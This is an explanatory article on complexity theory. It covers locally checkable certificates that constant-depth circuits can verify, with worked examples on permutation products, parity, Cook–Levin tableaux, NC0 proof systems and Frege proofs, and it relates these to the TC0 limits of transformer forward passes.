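# Locally checkable certificates that constant-depth circuits can verify

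## Constant-depth circuits and the answers they cannot check unaided

A locally checkable certificate is extra text that accompanies an answer and lets a checker confirm it through many small tests. Each test, called a local check, reads only a fixed, small number of symbols. An untrusted prover supplies both the answer and the certificate. The scheme must be complete, meaning that every true claim has a certificate the checker accepts. It must also be sound, meaning that a false claim has no such certificate, or that the checker accepts any certificate for it with only small probability.

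Locally checkable certificates come from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that measures how much time, memory or hardware a problem requires. They matter to artificial intelligence because developers use neural networks to grade the output of other neural networks, and a network with a fixed number of layers behaves like a circuit of fixed depth. Such a circuit cannot carry out a long chain of steps that each depend on the one before, so it cannot check some answers without a record of how the prover reached them.

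### Circuits and their classes

A Boolean circuit is a network of logic gates without loops. It takes bits as input, each gate computes a simple function of the bits it receives, such as AND, OR or NOT, and the last gate delivers the output. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and a gate's fan-in is the number of wires that enter it. A circuit's depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. Depth corresponds to running time, because gates on the same level can all work at once, but no gate can work before the gates that feed it.

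Each circuit handles inputs of only one length, so theorists study families of circuits, with one circuit for each input length n, and ask how size and depth grow with n. The four classes below all require polynomial size, meaning at most n^c gates for some constant c.

| Class | Depth | Gates | Can compute | Cannot compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NC0 | constant | AND, OR, NOT with at most two inputs | any function of a fixed number of bits | the AND of all n bits |
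| AC0 | constant | AND, OR, NOT with any number of inputs | the AND of all n bits | parity, majority |
| TC0 | constant | as AC0, plus majority gates | parity, majority, multiplication, sorting | the product of n permutations of five objects, if TC0 differs from NC1 |
| NC1 | proportional to log n | AND, OR, NOT with at most two inputs | the product of n permutations of five objects | no proven example among problems solvable in polynomial time |

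Each class contains the one above it. In NC0, an output bit at depth d can depend on at most 2^d input bits, so an NC0 circuit can run a test that reads a few symbols but not one that needs the whole input. A majority gate outputs 1 when at least half of its inputs are 1, which lets a TC0 circuit count. *Hardness of "Infinite Energy" Puzzles* (2026) notes that AC0 circuits cannot compute majority, so TC0 is strictly larger than AC0. Whether NC1 is strictly larger than TC0 is an open question.

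Certificates are best known for their role in defining another class, NP, which contains the problems whose yes-answers have polynomial-length certificates that a checker can verify in polynomial time. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying every group of 300, but checking a proposed group only requires looking up 44,850 pairs.

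An NP checker can take polynomially many steps, one after another. A constant-depth checker is much weaker, and it may need a certificate even for a problem that a laptop solves in a millisecond. In the Facebook problem, the certificate replaces a search. For a constant-depth checker, it can also replace a sequence of steps in which each step depends on the result of the one before.

### One pass of a transformer

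Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and sends them through a fixed stack of layers. Each trip through the stack, called a forward pass, yields one new token. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that a forward pass is a constant-depth computation. As restated in *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026), their theorem is that a circuit family in TC0 can compute the result of any single forward pass of a transformer with a fixed number of layers, an input of length at most polynomial in n, and numerical precision of order log n bits.

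The theorem is only an upper bound on what transformers can compute, so a trained transformer may well fail even at tasks that are easily within TC0.

He and his colleagues call such circuits shallow, referring only to their depth. A large model does an enormous amount of arithmetic in one pass, and a longer input requires more, which makes the circuit wider but does not add layers. Running the model a fixed number of times does not remove the limit, because a constant number of constant-depth stages still has constant depth. The limit lifts only when the number of passes grows with the input, as it can when a model writes out a chain of thought before answering.

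### A list of 1,000 permutations

Imagine five cups on a table and a list of 1,000 instructions, g₁ to g₁₀₀₀, each of which rearranges the cups. The prover claims that carrying them out in order has the same effect as one particular rearrangement, p. Five objects have 120 permutations, so each can be written in 7 bits, and the list takes 7,000 bits.

If the claim comes without a certificate, the checker has to compute the product. Multiplying from left to right takes 999 multiplications in a row. A better way is to multiply neighbours in pairs, which leaves 500 permutations after one round, 250 after two, and one after ten. A list of a million would take twenty rounds. The depth grows with the logarithm of the list's length, so the problem lies in NC1.

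David Barrington showed in the 1980s that the problem is also complete for NC1, meaning that every other problem in the class can be translated into it. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) gives a yes-or-no version: does the list multiply to the identity, the permutation that moves nothing? Checking p on its own is the same question, because the product equals p exactly when appending the inverse of p to the list makes the product the identity.

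Barrington's translation turns a circuit into a list of permutations of five objects whose product gives the circuit's output. A five-cycle α, which moves all five objects round in a single cycle, stands for "true", and the identity stands for "false". To compute the AND of two statements, the translation joins four lists. If the first statement is true, the first and third lists multiply to α and α⁻¹. If the second is true, the second and fourth multiply to β and β⁻¹, where β is another five-cycle. If either statement is false, both of its lists multiply to the identity, the other two cancel, and the total product is the identity. If both are true, the product is αβα⁻¹β⁻¹, and with five objects α and β can be chosen so that this is also a five-cycle. Negation needs only one extra fixed permutation, and OR follows from AND and negation. Each level of the original circuit makes the list at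 most about four times as long, so a circuit of depth c·log₂ n becomes a list of roughly n^(2c) permutations, which is still polynomial. With four objects or fewer the construction fails, and TC0 circuits can compute the product.

Therefore, no TC0 family can check bare products unless TC0 equals NC1, because such a family would give TC0 families for everything in NC1.

Now let the prover add a certificate: the 1,000 running products h₁ to h₁₀₀₀, where hᵢ records the combined effect of the first i instructions. At 7 bits each they take up another 7,000 bits. The checker makes 1,000 local checks:

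- Check 1 confirms that h₁ equals g₁.
- Check i, for every i from 2 to 1,000, confirms that hᵢ₋₁ followed by gᵢ gives hᵢ.
- The last of these also confirms that h₁₀₀₀ equals p.

No check depends on the result of another, since the prover has written down every value the checks use. Most checks read 21 bits, and the last reads 28. There are 120 × 120 = 14,400 correct ways to fill in hᵢ₋₁, gᵢ and hᵢ, so a circuit can compare the bits with all of them at once, using one AND gate for each correct pattern and an OR gate over the results. A final AND gate with 1,000 inputs accepts if every check passes. Apart from NOT gates at the inputs, the circuit has three levels and about 14.4 million gates. A list of a million permutations would need a thousand times as many gates but still only three levels.

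An honest prover passes every check, so the checker is complete. If all the checks pass, then h₁ is correct, so h₂ is correct, and so on up to h₁₀₀₀, which equals p. A false claim must therefore fail at least one check, which makes the checker sound. This 1,000-step argument is part of the proof that the checker is reliable, and the circuit does not have to carry it out. A false claim may fail only one check, because a dishonest prover can make a single false step in the middle and continue consistently from there. A checker that tried only ten of the 1,000 checks at random would then miss the error 99 times in 100.

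The certificate reduces only the depth of the computation, because the prover has already done the sequential part. The checker still does the equivalent of 999 multiplications, as many as it would take to compute the product from scratch, and it reads twice as much input.

The number 1,000 is only an example. For any fixed length, some circuit of depth two computes the product, though with an enormous number of gates, and a network with enough layers could carry out the ten rounds of pairing. The theorem applies when the list keeps growing but the depth stays fixed. The failure then extends beyond a few awkward lists. Drawing on a 2013 result of Eric Miles and Emanuele Viola, He and colleagues state that no shallow circuit does more than negligibly better than guessing when the permutations are drawn at random from A₅, the group of the 60 even permutations of five objects. This result must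 depend on the same conjecture, since shallow circuits could compute every such product if TC0 equalled NC1.

### Whether TC0 differs from NC1

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have proved or refuted the conjecture that TC0 and NC1 differ. Huang and colleagues described it as widely held in November 2025, and a year later *Applicative theories can count* (2026), a paper in mathematical logic, still listed the separation as an open problem. Its status needs rechecking because AI systems settled so much of complexity theory in autumn 2026. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science as of October 7, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, but none of their titles announces this separation.

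Results closer to this subject came in late November, when Anthropic released a proof that VP differs from VNP. This is an analogue of P versus NP for algebraic circuits, which add and multiply numbers instead of combining bits as Boolean circuits do. Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that the proof does not imply the Boolean counterpart and offers no technique strong enough to separate the traditional classes. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, discussed OpenAI's lower bounds from the same week, on matrix multiplication and the Fourier transform. Neither company's results address TC0 and NC1.

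The matrix multiplication paper also contains a lower bound for element distinctness, the problem of deciding whether all the items on a list are different. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (December 5, 2026) carries that bound over to Boolean circuits with fan-in two, whose size must grow faster than linearly. A constant-depth circuit can compare all pairs of items at once, so element distinctness is in AC0 and the bound cannot separate the classes.

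A separation would require a proof that TC0 circuits of any constant depth need more than polynomial size to compute the permutation product. Known methods fall well short of this. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) describes a superpolynomial lower bound for a single explicit function as a current frontier even at depth two. In 2016, Daniel Kane and Ryan Williams proved a depth-three lower bound of about n^1.5 gates, which *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* (2026) extends.

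Wide belief in a conjecture is also weaker evidence for it than it was a year ago. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced the exponential-time hypothesis, which holds that 3-SAT, a standard NP problem, requires time exponential in the number of variables. Researchers derived many other hardness results from it. OpenAI refuted it in October 2026, as Fortnow recounts in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). If TC0 turned out to equal NC1, shallow circuits could multiply permutations unaided, and the example above would no longer show a need for running records. Harder polynomial-time problems could still lie outside TC0, and running records would still help with those.

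### Parity, where no conjecture is needed

For AC0 the corresponding gap has been proved. The parity of a string of bits is 1 if the number of ones is odd and 0 if it is even. An AC0 circuit of depth d needs 2^(n^(1/(d−1))) gates to compute the parity of n bits, up to a constant factor in the exponent. *Short Point Lists for CNFs and Stronger Constant-Depth Circuit Hardness* (2026) notes that circuits of this size exist, so the bound is optimal. At depth three the exponent grows like the square root of n, so the required size grows faster than any polynomial.

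One way to prove the bound is to fix most of the input bits at random. An AND gate with many inputs will almost certainly receive a 0, and an OR gate with many inputs a 1, which fixes the gate's output. Repeating this level by level reduces the circuit to a function of very few bits. Parity never simplifies in this way, because flipping any free bit still flips the answer.

A constant-depth circuit can verify a claimed parity of input bits x₁ to xₙ if the prover supplies the running parities r₁ to rₙ, where rᵢ is the parity of the first i bits. The first check confirms that r₁ equals x₁, and each later check confirms that rᵢ is the parity of rᵢ₋₁ and xᵢ. The last running parity must match the claimed one. The condition in each later check holds for four of the eight possible settings of its three bits, so four AND gates and an OR gate are enough for each check. One more AND gate over all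 the checks completes a circuit of depth three with roughly 5n gates, not counting NOT gates at the inputs. Each check is in NC0, and only the final gate, which takes all n results as input, needs the unbounded fan-in of AC0.

He and colleagues place a transformer's forward pass in AC0 when its precision stays constant as the input grows, so a single pass of such a transformer cannot compute the parity of arbitrarily long inputs. The parity example sets no such limit on transformers with logarithmic precision, because a TC0 circuit can compute parity by counting.

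## Theorems on computation records: every step checked at once

Running products and running parities work as certificates because each step passes only a few bits to the next. An ordinary program passes on far more, since anything in its memory may matter later, and comparing two full snapshots of memory is not a local check. The Cook–Levin theorem, which Stephen Cook proved in 1971 and Leonid Levin in 1973, concerns satisfiability, the problem of whether some assignment of true and false makes a logical formula true. Its standard proof breaks the comparison of snapshots into small pieces using a tableau, a table whose rows are the successive states of a computation.

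### Building the tableau

The construction starts from a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer. The machine has a tape divided into cells, with one symbol in each, and a head that stands on one cell at a time. The machine is always in one of a fixed number of states. At each step, the current state and the symbol under the head determine which symbol the machine writes there, which state it enters, and whether the head moves one cell left, one cell right or not at all. A Turing machine can run any ordinary program with at most a polynomial slowdown.

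Row t of the tableau shows the tape after t steps, and column i shows the history of tape cell i. Each entry holds a tape symbol, and in each row the entry at the head's position also holds the machine's state. A run of T steps fits in T + 1 rows, counting row 0, and T + 1 columns, because a head that starts at cell 1 can get no further than cell T + 1. If the machine halts early, its last row repeats until the tableau is full. An extra column on each side holds a border symbol.

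For example, a machine that accepts strings with an even number of 1s can start on cell 1 in the state "even" and move right, switching between "even" and "odd" whenever it reads a 1. At the first blank cell, it accepts if the state is "even" and rejects if it is "odd". The machine has three tape symbols (0, 1 and blank) and four states (even, odd, accept and reject). Each tableau cell holds one of three plain symbols, one of twelve combinations of symbol and state, or the border symbol, so 4 bits are enough to encode the sixteen possibilities.

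Because the head moves at most one cell per step, the content of a cell at time t + 1 depends only on that cell and its two neighbours at time t. If the head is on none of the three, the symbol stays the same. Otherwise the machine's rules give the new content. A check can therefore use a window two rows high and three columns wide, comparing the middle cell of the lower row with the content computed from the three upper cells. The neighbouring windows check the other two lower cells.

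The checker makes these local checks:

- In the top row, each input cell must hold the corresponding bit of the actual input, every cell after the input must be blank, and the head must stand on cell 1 in the starting state.
- Every window must follow the machine's rules.
- In the bottom row, one agreed cell must hold the accepting state.

The checks on the top row prevent a prover from submitting a valid run on some other input. The last check can read a single fixed cell because any machine can be made to return to cell 1 before it accepts. The parity machine doesn't need this, since it always stops just after the input.

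A correct tableau of an accepting run passes every check. Conversely, suppose a tableau passes every check. Its top row is then the machine's true starting configuration. If row t is correct, the window checks ensure that row t + 1 is also correct. By induction, the whole tableau records the machine's true run, and that run accepts.

Now suppose a dishonest prover claims that the string 111 has an even number of ones. The prover changes one cell and then continues by the rules:

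| Time | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, even | 1 | 1 | blank |
| 1 | 1 | 1, odd | 1 | blank |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1, odd | blank |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | blank, even |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | blank, accept |

The forged cell is cell 3 at time 2. In the window centred on it, the upper cells are "1, odd", "1" and "blank". When the machine reads a 1 in the state "odd", it switches to "even" and moves right, so the lower middle cell should be "1, even". The other fifteen of the table's sixteen windows pass, as do the checks on the top row and the accepting cell, but the checker rejects if any check fails.

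### A circuit of depth two

Each window check involves four cells, or 16 bits. The three upper cells have 16³ = 4,096 possible contents, and each determines the contents of the lower middle cell. As in the circuit for the permutations, each window has 4,096 AND gates feeding an OR gate, and a final AND gate combines all the checks. The circuit therefore again has depth three.

The circuit also works without one of these levels. Of the 65,536 settings of a window's 16 bits, 61,440 are wrong, and each wrong setting has an OR gate that outputs 0 only on that setting. A window passes exactly when all of its OR gates output 1. The AND that combines them merges with the final AND, leaving one layer of OR gates and a single AND gate. These numbers depend on the machine, but for a given machine they are the same in every window and for every input length. The circuit's size is therefore a constant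 times the number of cells, and a polynomial-time machine has a circuit family in AC0.

An AND of ORs is also a logical formula. If the bits of the tableau are its variables and the input is fixed, the formula is satisfiable exactly when some tableau passes all the checks. This is how the Cook–Levin theorem translates every problem in NP into satisfiability. *The Cook-Levin Theorem* (Hadzilacos, 2025) gives a version without windows, with separate variables for the machine's state, its head position and the symbol in each cell. For a run of p(n) steps it has about p(n)² variables, but the formula's length grows like p(n)³ because, at each step, it needs a clause for every pair of positions to prevent the head from being in both. The windowed tableau needs no such clauses, since a row with one head can only lead to another row with one head.

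### All of NP

In an NP problem, the program that checks a witness w (the ordinary certificate) for an input x may need a long sequence of steps, which a constant-depth circuit may be unable to imitate. The prover can solve this by supplying w together with a tableau of the program's run on x and w. In the top row, the circuit compares the cells for x with the actual input. It requires only that each cell for w hold a plain 0 or 1, which prevents a prover from putting a second head there.

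To check that a large number N is composite, a program can multiply a pair of factors supplied as the witness. No AC0 circuit can multiply, because multiplying suitably padded numbers counts the ones in a string, and that count gives their parity, which AC0 circuits can't compute. But given a record of the long multiplication, an AC0 circuit can confirm every digit. Some problems don't need such a record. Krebs, Limaye and colleagues point out in *Small Depth Proof Systems* (2013) that an AC0 circuit can check directly that an assignment satisfies a Boolean formula. If the formula is written as an AND of ORs, the circuit evaluates it.

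Conversely, if a polynomial-time program can construct the AC0 circuits that check a problem's certificates, it can also evaluate them, so the problem is in NP. Krebs and colleagues therefore describe NP as the class of problems that have short proofs and AC0 verifiers. Restricting the checker from polynomial time to constant depth doesn't change which claims can be proved, but it makes the certificates longer.

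In *Verifying Proofs in Constant Depth* (2013), Beyersdorff, Datta and colleagues state this result as folklore, known to specialists but not credited to anyone in particular. They use a definition of proof that Stephen Cook and Robert Reckhow published in 1979. A proof system for a set of true statements is a function f whose outputs are exactly those statements, and a string w is a proof of x if f(w) = x. Cook and Reckhow require f to be computable in polynomial time.

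In the constant-depth version of a polynomial-time proof system f, each proof w comes with a tableau of the computation of f(w). A constant-depth circuit checks the tableau and outputs the statement in the bottom row if every check passes, or a fixed true statement otherwise. Every possible output is therefore true, and every true statement still has a proof. Translating an old proof into a new one takes polynomial time, since it only requires running the program and recording its steps. An AC0 system can therefore simulate any polynomial-time proof system with at most a polynomial increase in proof length.

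The folklore proposition extends beyond NP. Every set of statements that a computer can decide has a constant-depth proof system, and so does every other set if the circuits may be large enough. Any function of n bits is an OR of at most 2^n ANDs, so constant depth does not restrict circuits of exponential size. The result for NP is useful because its circuits have polynomial size.

### The length of the record

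A run of T steps needs a tableau of about T² cells. For a million steps that is a trillion cells, or half a terabyte at 4 bits per cell. Nearly all of these cells are copied from the previous row, because each row repeats the whole tape although only the part around the head has changed.

*Local reductions* (Jahanjou, Miles and Viola, 2014) describes a more compact record with T entries, one for each step. Each entry gives the program's state, its registers and the contents of the memory locations they point to, which takes a number of bits proportional to log T. One set of checks compares each entry with the next and confirms that the program followed its rules, assuming the values it read from memory were correct. To test that assumption, the construction sorts the entries by memory address and, for each address, by time. Every value the program reads should then match what the preceding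 entry left at that address, so checks on neighbouring entries are again enough.

An AC0 circuit cannot sort, because sorting a list of bits would reveal the majority symbol, which AC0 circuits cannot compute. The prover therefore also supplies the intermediate results of a sorting network, a fixed arrangement of comparisons, and the checker confirms each comparison separately. Kenneth Batcher's 1968 network sorts 2²⁰ entries, about a million, with roughly 100 million comparisons. That is 10,000 times fewer comparisons than a trillion cells, but each comparison involves many bits, so the actual saving is smaller, though it grows with T.

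A standard translation then turns the whole check into a 3-SAT formula, an AND of ORs with three terms each. The formula's length is T times a power of log T, and the certificate is an assignment that satisfies it. Jahanjou and colleagues credit this length to a series of papers from 1966 to 1991. They added a simpler way to find any given clause. For exponential-time computations, their circuit takes a clause's number and outputs the clause, with each output bit depending on only a constant number of input bits. The best earlier method at this length needed an NC1 circuit.

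One obstacle was finding entry i + 1 from i, which a check on neighbouring entries has to do. Adding 1 to a binary number can change every digit, as when 0111 becomes 1000, so some output digits depend on many input digits. Jahanjou and colleagues avoided the addition by using a network that routes each entry to the row of its successor, so the two entries to be compared have the same row number. They wanted such formulas to prove lower bounds on circuits. For verification, the result means that the wiring of even an exponentially large checker has a short description, from which any single check is easy to reconstruct.

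Even the compact record is longer than the computation it describes, so a checker that reads all of it reduces depth but not work, as with the list of permutations. In an NP problem, any reduction in work comes from the witness.

### Claims with no known short record

Anyone who has run a computation can write its tableau, a log of what happened, without further insight. If a program runs in polynomial time, its tableau has polynomial length whether the program accepts or rejects. The bottom row contains the accepting or rejecting state.

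Problems in NP lack this symmetry. If a prover claims that some delivery route through 100 towns is shorter than 500 kilometres, the route itself is the witness. If the prover claims instead that no such route exists, the checker has to rule out about 5 × 10¹⁵⁵ routes. A tableau of an exhaustive search could be checked locally, but it would be too long to write down. Cleverer search methods give shorter records, though no known method keeps them to polynomial length for every set of towns.

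Theorists usually study this difficulty through tautologies, formulas that are true under every assignment. Tautologies have polynomial-length proofs that a program can check in polynomial time if and only if NP equals coNP, the class of problems whose no-answers have short certificates. Most theorists believe that the two classes differ, although proving this would also prove that P differs from NP. Krebs and colleagues therefore believe that tautologies have no AC0 proof system. The same difficulty applies to a claim such as "no better plan exists" whenever finding the best plan is NP-hard.

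The barrier applies to the general problem, but many individual cases have short proofs. For example, if one job takes nine hours and the whole schedule takes nine hours, no schedule can be faster. A weaker notion of proof also avoids the barrier. Silvio Micali showed in *Computationally Sound Proofs* (2000) that every computation has a short certificate, given either a random function that all parties can query or a new complexity assumption. His method covers the hardest problems in coNP. Its proofs are sound only against provers with limited computing power, because certificates for false claims may exist but are too hard for such provers to find. An honest prover must still carry out the original computation.

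### Proofs that an NC0 circuit can check

Without its final AND gate, the tableau checker would be in NC0, but no single output bit could reliably indicate whether a long certificate is valid, because each would depend on only a tiny part of it.

Beyersdorff and colleagues therefore have the circuit output the theorem instead of a verdict. An NC0 proof system takes any string as a proof and outputs a statement of n bits, each of which depends on a constant number of proof bits. It is sound if every string produces a true statement, and complete if every true statement comes from some string. To verify a claim, a user runs the circuit on the proof and compares the output with the claim. In the AC0 system above, a faulty proof produced a fixed true statement. An NC0 circuit cannot do this, because no output bit can depend on whether all the other checks passed. It has to repair each fault where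 it occurs, which Krebs and colleagues compare to local error correction on a theorem and its proof.

The circuit for parity needs no repair step. To produce strings of n bits with an even number of ones, it takes any bits r₁ to rₙ₋₁ as the proof, sets r₀ and rₙ to 0, and outputs xᵢ = rᵢ₋₁ ⊕ rᵢ for each i, where ⊕ gives 1 when its two bits differ. The output always has even parity, because each proof bit is used in two output bits and cancels in the total. The circuit can produce every even string, since the string's running parities are a proof of it. With n = 5, for example, the proof 1101 produces 10111, which has four ones. Each output bit depends on at most two proof bits, although no AC0 circuit of polynomial size can decide whether a given string is even. The same construction works for permutations and every other finite group, with running products in place of running parities.

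For addition, the circuit does need to repair incorrect carries. The statements have the form a + b = s, where a and b each have n binary digits. A proof consists of two numbers α and β and a list of carries γ₁ to γₙ, with γ₀ set to 0. The carry from column i is correct if γᵢ₊₁ is the majority of αᵢ, βᵢ and γᵢ. If it is correct, the circuit outputs αᵢ and βᵢ as aᵢ and bᵢ. Otherwise it sets both aᵢ and bᵢ to γᵢ₊₁, which makes the claimed carry correct. The sum digit is sᵢ = aᵢ ⊕ bᵢ ⊕ γᵢ, and the last carry becomes the leading digit of the sum.

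For 3 + 1, the numbers in binary are 011 and 001, and the correct carries, from right to left, are 1, 1 and 0. Given these carries, the circuit outputs 3 + 1 = 4. Suppose a dishonest prover changes the second carry to 0. Without repair, the circuit would output 3 + 1 = 0. Instead, it detects that the middle column does not match its carry, sets both numbers' digits in that column to 0, and outputs the true statement 1 + 1 = 2.

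The same method works for some much harder problems. A 3-SAT instance with n variables can be written as a string with one bit for every possible clause, set to 1 if the clause is present. The proof is a proposed string and an assignment. For each clause, the circuit reads the clause's bit and the values of its three variables, and removes the clause if the assignment does not satisfy it. The output is always satisfiable, and every satisfiable instance is the output for some proof. Beyersdorff and colleagues also describe an NC0 proof system for circuits laid out on a grid, a problem as hard as any in polynomial time. The proof gives a value for every wire, and the NC0 circuit changes any gate that is inconsistent with the values on its wires.

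### Simple statements that NC0 cannot prove

Exact-OR is the set of strings that contain exactly one 1. These strings are easy to recognise, but Exact-OR has no NC0 proof system. Beyersdorff and colleagues prove this by counting proofs. For strings of length n, an NC0 proof system would use proofs of some length m, and each output bit would depend on at most c proof bits, where c is a constant. For each position i, some proof must produce the string whose only 1 is at position i. If the proof bits that determine this 1 stay fixed, the 1 stays in place however the other bits change, and soundness forces all the other output bits to stay 0. At least 2^(m−c) proofs therefore produce this string. Each proof produces only one string, so the n strings need at least n·2^(m−c) proofs in total. There are only 2^m proofs, so n is at most 2^c, which is false for large n because c is constant.

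If every output bit depends on ten proof bits, the system can handle strings of at most 1,024 bits. In general, c must be at least log₂ n. A circuit of depth d gives c at most 2^d, so the depth must be at least log₂ log₂ n. This rules out constant depth, but the bound grows very slowly. For a string of a million bits, some output bit must depend on at least 20 proof bits, and the circuit must have depth at least five.

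Majority, the set of strings with more ones than zeros, has no NC0 proof system either, though the proof is harder. Each output bit depends on a constant number of proof bits, so only a constant number of proof bits can influence a large share of the output. Roughly, the argument finds an output bit that can be switched by a set S of proof bits that together influence fewer than half of the output positions. It then takes a string with the smallest possible majority of ones and a 1 in every position that S influences, which the proof system must be able to produce. Changing the bits in S so that the chosen output bit becomes 0 can turn other ones into zeros but cannot create new ones, so the system outputs a string without a majority and is therefore not sound.

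Krebs and colleagues showed that depth proportional to log log n is enough for Majority, and for every set of strings that a finite automaton (a machine with a fixed amount of memory) can recognise. For automata, the proof divides the string into halves, quarters and so on, and labels each piece with the automaton's state at both ends. Each output bit depends on the labels of the roughly log n pieces that contain it. If the labels of a piece are inconsistent, the circuit replaces that part of the string with a stored string that takes the automaton from the claimed starting state to the claimed final state.

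Whether a problem has an NC0 proof system therefore depends little on how hard the problem is. Some of the hardest problems in NP have one, but Exact-OR does not. The encoding matters too, since the system for 3-SAT relies on a separate bit for each possible clause. NC0 proofs can be at most linearly long, and Beyersdorff and colleagues use this limit to show that some problems in NP have no NC0 proof system whose circuits are easy to construct. In 2013 Krebs and colleagues could not rule out an NC0 system for tautologies, although even an AC0 system would imply that NP equals coNP.

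### Verdicts from NC0 after an exchange of messages

An NC0 checker can give a meaningful verdict if it can use randomness and question the prover. Applebaum, Ishai and Kushilevitz describe the usual method in *From Secrecy to Soundness*. The checker disguises its real question and sends it with a decoy whose answer it already knows. A cheating prover who cannot tell the two apart risks answering the decoy incorrectly.

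The checker has little to do, as the example of parity shows. To verify the parity of x₁ to xₙ, it tosses coins r₁ to rₙ, sets r₀ to 0, and forms the disguised string yᵢ = xᵢ ⊕ rᵢ₋₁ ⊕ rᵢ. The parity of y is the parity of x XORed with rₙ, since the other coins cancel. The checker makes a decoy string z the same way from fresh coins, with zᵢ = r′ᵢ₋₁ ⊕ r′ᵢ and parity r′ₙ. Both strings are uniformly random, so the prover cannot tell them apart when the checker sends them in random order.

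The prover returns the parity of each string. The checker compares the decoy's answer with r′ₙ and XORs the other answer with rₙ to get the parity of x. To get a false claim accepted, the prover must answer wrongly for y and correctly for z, and its chance of guessing which is which is one half, regardless of its computing power. Each bit the checker sends depends on at most six bits. The verdict also depends on six bits: the two answers, the two coins rₙ and r′ₙ, the coin that set the order, and the claimed parity.

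In *Verifying and decoding in constant depth*, Goldwasser, Gutfreund and colleagues (2007) obtained NC0 verifiers for all of PSPACE, according to *Delegating Computation* by Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum (2017). PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. It contains coNP, so an NC0 verifier can check even the claim that no better plan exists. The verifier may use polynomially many processors and exchange polynomially many bits with the prover. In the classical protocols for PSPACE, however, the honest prover needs more than polynomial time.

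These verifiers have constant soundness error, and an NC0 verdict cannot reduce it below a constant. If a verdict depends on c bits and some combination of coins and messages makes the verifier accept, a dishonest prover can always send the messages in that combination. The coins then match it with probability at least 1 in 2^c. Repeating the exchange k times and accepting only if every run passes reduces an error of one half to 1 in 2^k. If k grows with the input, combining the results takes an AND gate with many inputs, which puts the verifier in AC0.

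A related method checks a program by calling it on other inputs. Gutfreund, Healy and colleagues (2007), in *A (De)constructive Approach to Program Checking*, constructed checkers that are provably shallower than the best possible program for the task. Their checkers for matrix multiplication, inversion, determinant and rank have constant depth. The program under test does the deep part of the computation, even though it is not assumed to be correct.

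A constant-depth verifier can still need a large circuit. Campanelli and Gennaro, in *Fine-Grained Secure Computation*, wanted verifiers with constant depth and nearly linear size, but saw no way to get both from existing methods of this kind. For problems that circuits of polylogarithmic depth can solve, the protocol in *Delegating Computation* has a verifier that runs in nearly linear time and an honest prover that runs in polynomial time. However, the verifier does arithmetic in finite fields, which according to Campanelli and Gennaro requires TC0 circuits, and it exchanges many rounds of messages with the prover.

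## Theorems on step-by-step proofs: what makes a line checkable on its own

People and reasoning programs usually record their arguments as proofs, in which each line follows from lines above it, rather than as tableaux. A constant-depth circuit can check the lines of many such proofs directly, without a tableau. Whether it can check a given proof this way depends on how much each line states.

### A proof of five lines

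*The Relative Efficiency of Propositional Proof Systems* (Cook and Reckhow, 1979) defines a derivation as a finite sequence of lines, each of which is either a hypothesis or follows from earlier lines by a rule of inference. A rule is a pattern, such as modus ponens, which infers B from A and A → B ("if A, then B") for any formulas A and B. An axiom scheme is a rule without premises, so any formula that fits its pattern may appear as a line. A derivation without hypotheses is a proof.

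A Frege system, named after the logician Gottlob Frege, has a finite list of such rules from which every logical consequence of given formulas can be derived. Because the list is finite, no step uses more than some fixed number of premises. Cook and Reckhow's adaptation of Frege's original system has modus ponens and six axiom schemes. Two of the schemes are enough to prove p → p:

- Scheme K: A → (B → A)
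- Scheme S: (C → (B → A)) → ((C → B) → (C → A))

| Line | Formula | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | p → ((p → p) → p) | scheme K |
| 2 | (p → ((p → p) → p)) → ((p → (p → p)) → (p → p)) | scheme S |
| 3 | (p → (p → p)) → (p → p) | modus ponens, lines 1 and 2 |
| 4 | p → (p → p) | scheme K |
| 5 | p → p | modus ponens, lines 4 and 3 |

To check line 5, a circuit first looks up lines 4 and 3. For each line number j, AND gates pass on the symbols of line j only if the citation equals j, and OR gates combine the results. The circuit then checks that, with the outer brackets that the table leaves out, line 3 consists of an opening bracket, line 4, an arrow, line 5 and a closing bracket. The position of the arrow depends on the length of line 4, so the circuit tries every possible length at once.

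Similar circuits check the other lines, all in parallel. A final AND gate accepts if every line passes and the last line is the claim. The same induction as for the running products shows that the checker is sound.

The circuit must also confirm that each citation refers to an earlier line. Otherwise a dishonest prover could add a sixth line, "p, by modus ponens from lines 6 and 5". The formulas fit modus ponens, since line 5 is p → p, but line 6 uses itself as a premise, and p is not a tautology.

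### Proofs without citations

If the prover leaves out the citations, the circuit can try every pair of earlier lines and accept a line if some pair works. This adds an OR gate to each line's check, but the depth still does not grow with the length of the proof. A proof of 1,000 lines needs about 332 million tests of modus ponens without citations and at most 1,000 with them.

The search stays polynomial because each rule has a fixed number of premises. If each rule has at most k premises, there are roughly N^(k+1) combinations of N lines to test. If a step could combine any number of earlier lines, there would be up to 2^N sets of premises to test.

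### Brackets and pointers

To check an axiom, the circuit has to divide a line into the parts that A, B and C stand for. It can try all possible divisions at once, but it must also confirm that each part is a complete formula with matching brackets. A TC0 circuit can do this by counting, but an AC0 circuit cannot. Adding n opening brackets before a string of n brackets, and n closing brackets after it, gives a string that is balanced exactly when the original has as many opening as closing brackets. A circuit that recognised balanced strings could therefore test whether a string has as many ones as zeros and, with suitable padding, compute parity, which AC0 circuits cannot do.

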